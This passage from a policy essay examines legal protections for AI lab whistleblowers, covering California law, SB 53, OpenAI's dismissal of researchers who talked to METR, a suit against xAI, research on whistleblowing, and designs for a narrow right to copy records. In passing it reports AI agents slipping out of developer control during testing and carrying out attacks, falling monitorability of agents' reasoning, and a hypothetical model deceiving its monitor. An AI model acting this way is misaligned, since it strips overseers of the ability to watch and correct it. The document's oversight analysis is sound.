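If the engineer in the running example had sent her incident log to METR instead of the Attorney General, she would have lost most of her protection, even though METR would probably understand the log better. Federal trade secret immunity might still help her if she gave METR the log in confidence, solely so that METR could pass it to an official. None of the three researchers has claimed to have done this.

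If OpenAI authorised the contacts, the researchers broke no duty, and the dispute is about what they were allowed to share. But unless some other law forbade it, at-will employment would have allowed OpenAI to dismiss Korbak for talking to the evaluator METR in a way it disliked, even if he had permission to talk to METR and broke no rule.

A retaliation claim would therefore probably depend on what the three had said inside the company. Korbak says he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, and he believes he was fired for it. He also says he complained that METR wouldn't get enough access. Balesni took his proposal to a board member and an executive. These recipients are eligible, or very likely eligible, under both California statutes.

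It is harder to show that the law protected the content of the warnings. Section 1102.5 protects disclosures about suspected violations of law, and no law required OpenAI to give METR more access or to avoid a particular model design. The warnings about monitoring would qualify if OpenAI had promised such monitoring in its published safety framework and broken that promise with the new designs, because SB 53 requires developers to comply with their own frameworks.

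SB 53's whistleblower chapter may suit Korbak and Balesni better, since it also covers dangers that break no law. Both had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, so they have a good argument that they were responsible for assessing critical safety incidents, which would make them covered employees. According to Korbak and colleagues, Korbak had also worked on finding the cause of a drop in monitorability in models of Astra's class. A measured drop is much more specific than a general worry about where the industry is heading, but he would still have to connect it to harm on the scale that SB 53 requires.

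If they got that far and showed that their warnings contributed to their dismissals, OpenAI would have the harder task of proving that it would have dismissed them anyway for mishandling information. Evidence that other staff used disappearing messages with outsiders and kept their jobs would badly weaken that defence. OpenAI would probably win if it had evidence of a real leak of model designs.

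None of the three appears to have sued or filed a complaint by late November 2026, though a complaint to an agency needn't be public. They still have time, because an employee generally has three years to sue for damages under section 1102.5.

### Congress and the Attorney General

Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, reacted to the first reports by saying, "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers." On 29 October he was one of twenty House Democrats who wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Constantin (2026) describes the letter in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. It asks Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information, and to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November. The lawmakers want to know what the three shared, with whom, why that was a reason for dismissal, and whether OpenAI has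 dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies.

The letter also repeats a New York Times report that two other employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had left these warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter from Casar. OpenAI does not seem to have published an answer to the October letter. A letter from individual members is only a request, and Democrats did not yet control the House committees that could have issued a subpoena.

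California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has that power, and his experience with OpenAI is relevant to how valuable employees' records are. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that he opened an investigation of the Hugging Face breach in September 2026 and sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. It also alleges that OpenAI responded to subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that every major lab had found the same problem, and no court has tested the allegations.

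If Bonta's account is right, a subpoena may produce very little for months, which weakens the usual advice that an employee should describe a record and let the regulator demand it from the company. An employee who had worked on those incidents could tell the state which logs exist and what they are called, and section 1102.5 would protect her from retaliation for giving that evidence. No published account suggests that Korbak, Balesni or Wang did so. OpenAI examined their phones in the same month that Bonta opened his investigation, but the leak is enough to explain the timing.

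### Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI

Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, sued xAI and its parent SpaceX in a California state court on 9 June 2026 (Reuters, in Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, 2026). Kim joined xAI in 2024 as one of its early employees and became a senior manager within months. He alleges that Musk expected the company to test its models properly, but that his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored Musk's instructions and rejected the safety measures Kim proposed for the chatbot Grok. He says Ba abruptly dismissed him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders.

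Kim claims retaliation and wrongful discharge under California law and asks for unspecified damages. Neither company immediately responded to Reuters' request for comment. No ruling or settlement appears to have become public since.

Unlike Haugen, Kim complained inside the company, according to Reuters' summary. California's section 1102.5 protects complaints to a supervisor as fully as reports to an agency. Kim can't rely on SB 53's whistleblower chapter, which took effect three months after his dismissal, so he has to connect his safety concerns to breaches of the law. His lawyers try to do this in the legal complaint, which says he warned that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", from encouraging discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction.

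xAI can answer that this was a prediction, not a report of a violation. Kim's reply might be that an employee shouldn't have to wait for the violation before she warns of it, or that some of the conduct was already unlawful. He can also fall back on the public policy exception, which is what a claim of wrongful discharge usually means in California. If the case reaches a decision on this point, it would help to settle how far the state's general law protects AI safety staff who see a danger before anyone has broken a rule.

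### What the labs' own policies promise

OpenAI became the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, a few months after the dispute over its exit agreements. Transformer describes the policy as quite general, with little detail on the protections for employees who use it. Reports go through the legal team, which would also defend the company if the employee later sued. OpenAI says the policy protects the right to make protected disclosures. Read literally, that assurance adds almost nothing to what the law already requires, and it doesn't cover anyone who goes to a journalist or, without permission, to an evaluator.

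Anthropic was about to publish its own policy in December 2025, according to the same article. It had made an earlier promise in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers how it manages catastrophic risks. Anthropic said it would not use non-disparagement agreements in a way that could discourage current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. This goes further than a promise about regulators, but it covers only what employees may say, not which documents they may take.

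Karl Koch of the AI Whistleblower Initiative wants companies to also publish how many employees use their internal reporting channels and what happened to those reports. OpenAI had not committed to this by December 2025. Koch said an AI company he didn't name sent his group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for more openness about these channels.

Safety staff deal with evaluators far more often than with regulators, so the rules on talking to evaluators may matter more to them than the whistleblowing policies. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that METR's staff would get "employee-like access" to its systems. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR's staff, except for a few categories that include model architectures. Anthropic's employees therefore have a fairly clear rule to follow, which Korbak says he lacked at OpenAI.

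In November OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the evaluators get some of the same internal resources as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data and discussions with the staff responsible. But Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

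Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The terms, which Zvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, do let Apollo report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. A company has fair reasons to check a claim before an outsider publishes it. The rule on conversations is much harder to defend, because an employee who thinks her managers are hiding a danger must let the company know she wants to talk about it. The Attorney General's hotline offers her more privacy and better protection.

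## Do legal protections bring more disclosures, and should they cover copying?

Legal protections probably bring more disclosures, but the best studies measure what happens when being fired does employees less harm or reporting pays them more, not the effect of banning retaliation. These studies cover fraud and workplace safety, not AI companies, and none tests whether a right to copy documents changes what employees do.

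### When dismissal hurts less

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied safety complaints that workers in the United States made to the regulator. They tested whether fear of dismissal kept people quiet by using large increases in unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly without changing the law on retaliation.

Complaints rose after benefits increased. Violations and penalties rose too, which suggests that the extra complaints had merit. The effect appeared mainly in firms with poor employee relations or weak internal controls, where retaliation is more likely, as one would expect if higher benefits made people less afraid to complain.

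An abstract of the same research, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimates that a law that fully prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints by 36.9%. This is an extrapolation, because no law does that. A typical statute lets a dismissed employee sue and perhaps win years later, as Vannoy did after five and a half years, so it probably increases complaints by much less.

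How much the employer stands to lose also matters. Workplace injuries fell substantially in American states whose courts adopted the public policy exception, but statutes against retaliation made workplaces safer only where employers faced strong penalties. By that measure, the $10,000 penalty in California's section 1102.5 would do little.

### When reporting pays

*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) studied more than 5,000 lawsuits that whistleblowers filed under the False Claims Act between 1994 and 2012. The act gives a successful whistleblower 15 to 30% of what the government recovers. Three federal appeals court decisions, issued at different times, made these lawsuits more lucrative in some parts of the country, for example by raising the available damages or penalties. The researchers compared how the lawsuits changed in trial courts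 bound by each decision with how they changed in other trial courts.

Whistleblowers filed 6.9% more lawsuits where the rewards had grown. The Justice Department investigated those lawsuits for 36.5% longer, joined about 3% more of them, and about 3% more ended in a settlement. The researchers found neither the increase in baseless claims nor the drop in attempts to raise problems inside the company first that critics of rewards had predicted. They interpret the results as a sign that the new cases were worth investigating. Longer investigations alone could mean the cases were more confusing, but the rise in settlements makes the researchers' interpretation more convincing.

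The same study followed up to 1,168 of the whistleblowers. By their own account in court papers, more than a third lost their jobs and only 21% escaped retaliation. Their incomes were 7.3 to 8.6% lower than those of similar colleagues at the same firm, or about $5,500 to $6,500 a year, while the expected reward was about $140,000. But the researchers inferred income from the median in each person's neighbourhood, so someone who lost a large salary but stayed in the same house would show almost no loss. The true loss could therefore be higher. The expected reward is an average, and a whistleblower whose case fails gets nothing.

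Employees are an important source of information about fraud, but far from the only one. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined all reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. An earlier version (Dyck et al., 2007) found that employees revealed 19% of the frauds, ahead of industry regulators (16%), the media and auditors (14% each) and the SEC (6%). The published study found that employees revealed a much larger share in health care, where the False Claims Act often offers a reward, than in other industries. But health care differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may not explain the gap, and the study couldn't include frauds that nobody reported.

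### Would AI lab employees respond the same way?

Unemployment benefits would make almost no difference to an AI researcher. California has long capped them at $450 a week, while Kokotajlo had nearly $2 million of equity at stake. A law that restores salary but not equity may leave an AI lab employee uncompensated for most of her loss. She could probably find another job more easily than most people in these studies, though perhaps not at a rival lab, which would also worry about its documents.

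AI lab employees are also easier to identify. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, estimates that hundreds or perhaps low thousands of people worldwide could spot critical problems over the next few years. Anyone in a warehouse could report a blocked fire exit, but a report describing an unpublished test may point to a team of eight. Anonymity protects these employees much less, so their decision to report may depend more on how the law protects them after the company identifies them.

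Money may matter less to AI safety staff than to people who report fraud. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) randomly sampled 30 whistleblowers from public lists of notable cases. The cases ranged from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, while money played a part for 27%, although rewards were rarely available. Fear of retaliation discouraged more than 40%, and 57 to 67% suffered retaliation.

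The sample is small and includes only people who reported successfully and became well known. It therefore provides little evidence about the colleagues who stayed silent, whom a new law would have to encourage to report. Beri and Baker tried to correct for whistleblowers' obvious interest in sounding principled, but they had to judge motives largely from interviews and press reports.

The few known cases from AI companies suggest that employees usually raise concerns internally first. Koch's AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has collected six cases with publicly named whistleblowers and 16 anonymous ones. According to AIWI, all six named people tried internal channels first, compared with only half of Beri and Baker's sample. Six cases are too few to establish a pattern, but if it holds, AI companies will often hear about a concern before any regulator does and have time to restrict the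 employee's access to the records.

### Do AI employees know and trust their channels?

Labenz summarised AIWI's survey of frontier lab employees in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an interview with Koch. Most respondents did not know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy. About half were not confident they could tell whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern, and more than 90% couldn't name an organisation that supports whistleblowers. Ganz and Koch report that every respondent was "not very confident" or "not confident at all" that the government would understand their concerns and act on them.

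AIWI's *AI Companies*, a campaign page calling for labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, quotes a respondent who expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Anti-retaliation law deals poorly with such consequences. An employee can prove that her company dismissed her, but it is harder to prove that her manager stopped giving her interesting work because she made a report. A former insider also told AIWI that managers would automatically learn if someone took the company's training on internal whistleblowing.

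This is weak evidence. Neither Ganz and Koch nor the campaign page gives the number of respondents, and a unanimous answer suggests there weren't many. People who answer a whistleblowing charity's survey are probably more worried than their colleagues. AIWI provides support to whistleblowers and lobbies for stronger laws, so it has an interest in finding that both are needed. Labenz isn't neutral either, since he has donated to AIWI and says OpenAI dropped him from a testing programme for GPT-4 after he took his concerns to its board.

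Still, the findings fit what researchers have seen in other industries. Heese and Leonelli (2025) write in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* that employees are often unaware of regulators' whistleblowing programmes and unsure whether officials will investigate a tip. If that is also true at AI labs, legal protections will change little unless employees know about them. SB 53's requirement that developers notify covered employees of their rights may then matter as much as some of the rights.

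The distrust of government may also have eased since the survey. Ganz and Koch note that the California Attorney General's office has announced that it is hiring an AI expert, and the office has since sued OpenAI over its agents' attacks. A newer survey could show whether this has changed employees' views, and AIWI has developed one with Coventry University for staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Because anonymous respondents can't be asked to prove where they work, the survey includes questions that only people in the industry should be able to answer. No results appear to be public yet.

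### The argument over a right to copy

Proposals for AI whistleblower laws mostly concern who may report, what they may report and whom they may tell. LawAI names three main choices for legislators, none of them about copying: whether to create a reporting process, how far protection should extend, and whether to void contracts that waive that protection. LawAI later found that the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act met almost all of its recommendations, although the bill doesn't mention documents. Article 21 of the EU's Whistleblowing Directive is the clearest model for a right to copy.

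Supporters of a right to copy documents can argue that regulators need proof, that records can disappear, and that legal tests with six or seven factors deter cautious employees. Opponents can reply that copies may leak model designs, that companies can't easily police bulk copying, and that a regulator can demand the records itself.

#### Can the regulator get the records itself?

If a regulator could always obtain the records quickly, the employee would rarely need to copy them. She could write down the title and date of a log and let an official request it. This works if the official can compel the company to hand it over, knows exactly what to ask for, and acts before anyone deletes the file.

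California's Attorney General can subpoena AI labs, but he may not get much that way if his account of OpenAI's response to his subpoenas is right. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation probably has more expertise, but it can't compel a lab to produce anything.

Ganz and Koch propose making the labs report the dangers themselves instead. They point out that SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services set the details of the risk assessments it receives, so the office could demand specifics that companies now leave out. This would reduce the burden on employees but not remove it, because an official may need an insider to tell her that an assessment is incomplete, and the insider may need a document to prove it.

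The case for letting employees copy records as proof is strongest when the dispute is technical. If an engineer says that a model deceived its monitor, the company may answer that she misread an ordinary error. With only her summary, an official would have to choose between the two accounts, but a copy of the log could settle the question. An official without the right expertise may not understand the log, however, and would then learn more from the engineer's explanation.

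A lab that deliberately deletes a log to obstruct a federal investigation commits a serious crime. Logs are more likely to disappear through routine deletion, because AI agents produce enormous numbers of them and storing them all is expensive. The employee may also lose access to a log that still exists. If the company suspends her account the same afternoon she raises a concern internally, she can't check the log's title, its date or her own memory of it.

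#### Does uncertainty about copying deter people?

Legal uncertainty about copying very likely deters some whistleblowers, though nobody seems to have measured how many. LawAI argues that reducing uncertainty in any way is likely to lead more people to come forward, which is plausible but not evidence about copying in particular. Half of the survey's respondents doubted their ability to recognise a serious concern, which suggests that many AI employees are cautious. A cautious employee who asks a lawyer whether she may copy a log will hear about Niswander, Quinlan, trade secrets and section 502 of California's Penal Code, and might reasonably decide to keep quiet.

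Even so, most people who don't report may have reasons other than fear of the rules on copying. An employee who believes the government won't understand her report has little reason to make one, even if the law lets her copy documents. A right to copy would mostly help those who already want to report but hesitate over how to do it.

A clear rule would also help companies. Under a factor test, a lab that discovers a copied log must guess whether a court will call the copying reasonable. If it fires the employee and the court disagrees with its guess, it may owe years of back pay.

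#### Leaks and thieves

Besides the risk that rivals could get a lab's secrets by hiring its employees, LawAI warns that public disclosure of a dangerous capability could help criminals or foreign powers reproduce it. This second risk applies to safety records as well as model designs, because the log of a biological weapons test may contain the model's alarming answers.

Both dangers depend heavily on where the copy goes. A confidential report to the Attorney General doesn't hand a secret to a rival, and the official has no use for model weights. The copy is more exposed while it is still on a personal laptop or in a private email account. A company can fairly object to an email like the one Erhart sent his mother, even if it accepts that the regulator should see the documents.

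The opponents' best point is probably that bulk copying is hard to police. A security team that sees 4,000 files leave the network can't tell right away whether the employee is a whistleblower or a thief. A law that made the team wait could let a thief escape with the files, but an immediate investigation may uncover a genuine whistleblower report.

But immunity needn't prevent an investigation. A lab could still lock the employee's account and ask questions, but it couldn't punish copying that turned out to meet the law's conditions. A law that protects copying only when the files are delivered to an official wouldn't cover the kind of theft prosecutors accused Linwei Ding of. A thief could send an official a few files as an excuse, so the law would have to protect only the files he delivered and leave him liable for the rest.

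Together, these arguments support a right to copy a small number of relevant records for a regulator, but not a right to take a folder because something in it might matter.

### Designs for a narrow right

Legislators could combine several limits and supports. Some already exist in other laws, and others come from people who have written about AI whistleblowing.

| Design | Source | Reduces leaks? | Saves records from deletion? |
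|---|---|---|---|
| Only records the employee may already open | EU Directive, in part | Yes, if few people can open model designs | Yes, for the records she copies |
| Delivery only to an official or a lawyer | Federal trade secret immunity | Yes | No effect |
| A secure government channel | LawAI | Yes, especially in transit | No effect |
| A duty to preserve records after a report | No clear sponsor in the AI debate | Yes, because she needs fewer copies | Yes, if the notice arrives in time |
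| Rewards | Beri and Baker | No, and may encourage bulk copying | No effect |

An American legislature that wanted to protect model designs could choose a stricter rule than the EU's Article 21 and cover only records that employees use or come across in their jobs. That would protect the engineer in the running example for her twelve-page log but not for most of her folder. It would also exclude the product engineer who hears a rumour about a failed test and goes looking for an explanation. The EU requires whistleblowers to reasonably believe that the information is necessary to reveal the breach. This is a better safeguard against bulk copying than a limit on the number of files, because one file can hold an entire model design.

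A law protecting employees who copy documents could let them give the copies to the same recipients as the federal trade secret immunity does, but also cover dangers that involve no violation of law. Those recipients include lawyers, which is sensible because a lawyer can remove privileged memos and irrelevant files before the government receives anything.

In its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), LawAI proposed a government hotline or office for AI whistleblowers and argued that companies would benefit too, because officials would handle their secrets securely. In a later explainer, it suggested that industry would worry less if the law protected only disclosures made through this channel. For a federal channel, LawAI preferred an agency with experience of sensitive AI information, and considered the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry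 and Security the natural choice at the time.

If the channel is exclusive and the agency is slow, or its leaders are friendly with the company, the employee has nowhere else to go. A law could avoid this by requiring her to use the channel for documents but letting her describe the danger to any official or member of Congress. Beri and Baker stress that officials would also need enough staff to read what they receive. They recommend anonymous reporting, either through a lawyer or an online platform, and advice for people who aren't sure they have reasonable cause to suspect a violation.

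Such advice could prevent some copying. According to The Cognitive Revolution, AIWI's Third Opinion service lets an employee anonymously ask independent experts questions without sharing confidential information or naming her employer. If an expert tells her that the result she saw is harmless, she has no reason to copy the log.

**Preservation.** A duty to keep records would weaken the argument for copying more than any other design on the list. Federal law offers a partial model, under which officials can require an email or phone provider to preserve a customer's records for 90 days while they seek a court order. An AI regulator with a similar power could order a lab to preserve the records an employee describes, then subpoena them later.

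But a company that receives a preservation notice learns that someone has talked. A notice about one log, sent the day after a tense meeting, could identify the engineer even without naming her. A standing duty to keep all safety tests and incident logs for, say, two years would avoid this because it would apply whether or not anyone had reported anything. The company would pay for more storage, but a duty limited to these records should be affordable for a large frontier developer.

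Beri and Baker recommend paying whistleblowers a share of the penalty, perhaps the 10 to 30% that the SEC pays. Dey and colleagues provide reasonable evidence that larger rewards bring more good cases. But a percentage of a small penalty is worth little. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so a whistleblower would receive at most $100,000 to $300,000 for a single violation. To match the nearly $2 million that Kokotajlo risked, a 30% reward would need penalties of about $6.7 million. If the danger breaks no law, the state collects no penalty and the employee gets nothing, however valuable her report is. A fixed payment for useful information would suit such cases better, but officials would have to decide how much to pay for a warning about a disaster that never happened.

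Rewards could also encourage excessive copying, because an employee who hopes for a share of a penalty has a reason to take every file that might increase it. A legislature that offers rewards should therefore make payment depend on staying within the limits on copying.

For some foreign employees, the most useful reform may be access to a different visa. Beri and Baker suggest offering foreign AI whistleblowers S visas, which the United States gives to foreign informants who help law enforcement. A researcher on an employer-sponsored visa may have only 60 days after dismissal to find a new sponsor or leave the country. Winning a retaliation claim years later won't help her much with that.
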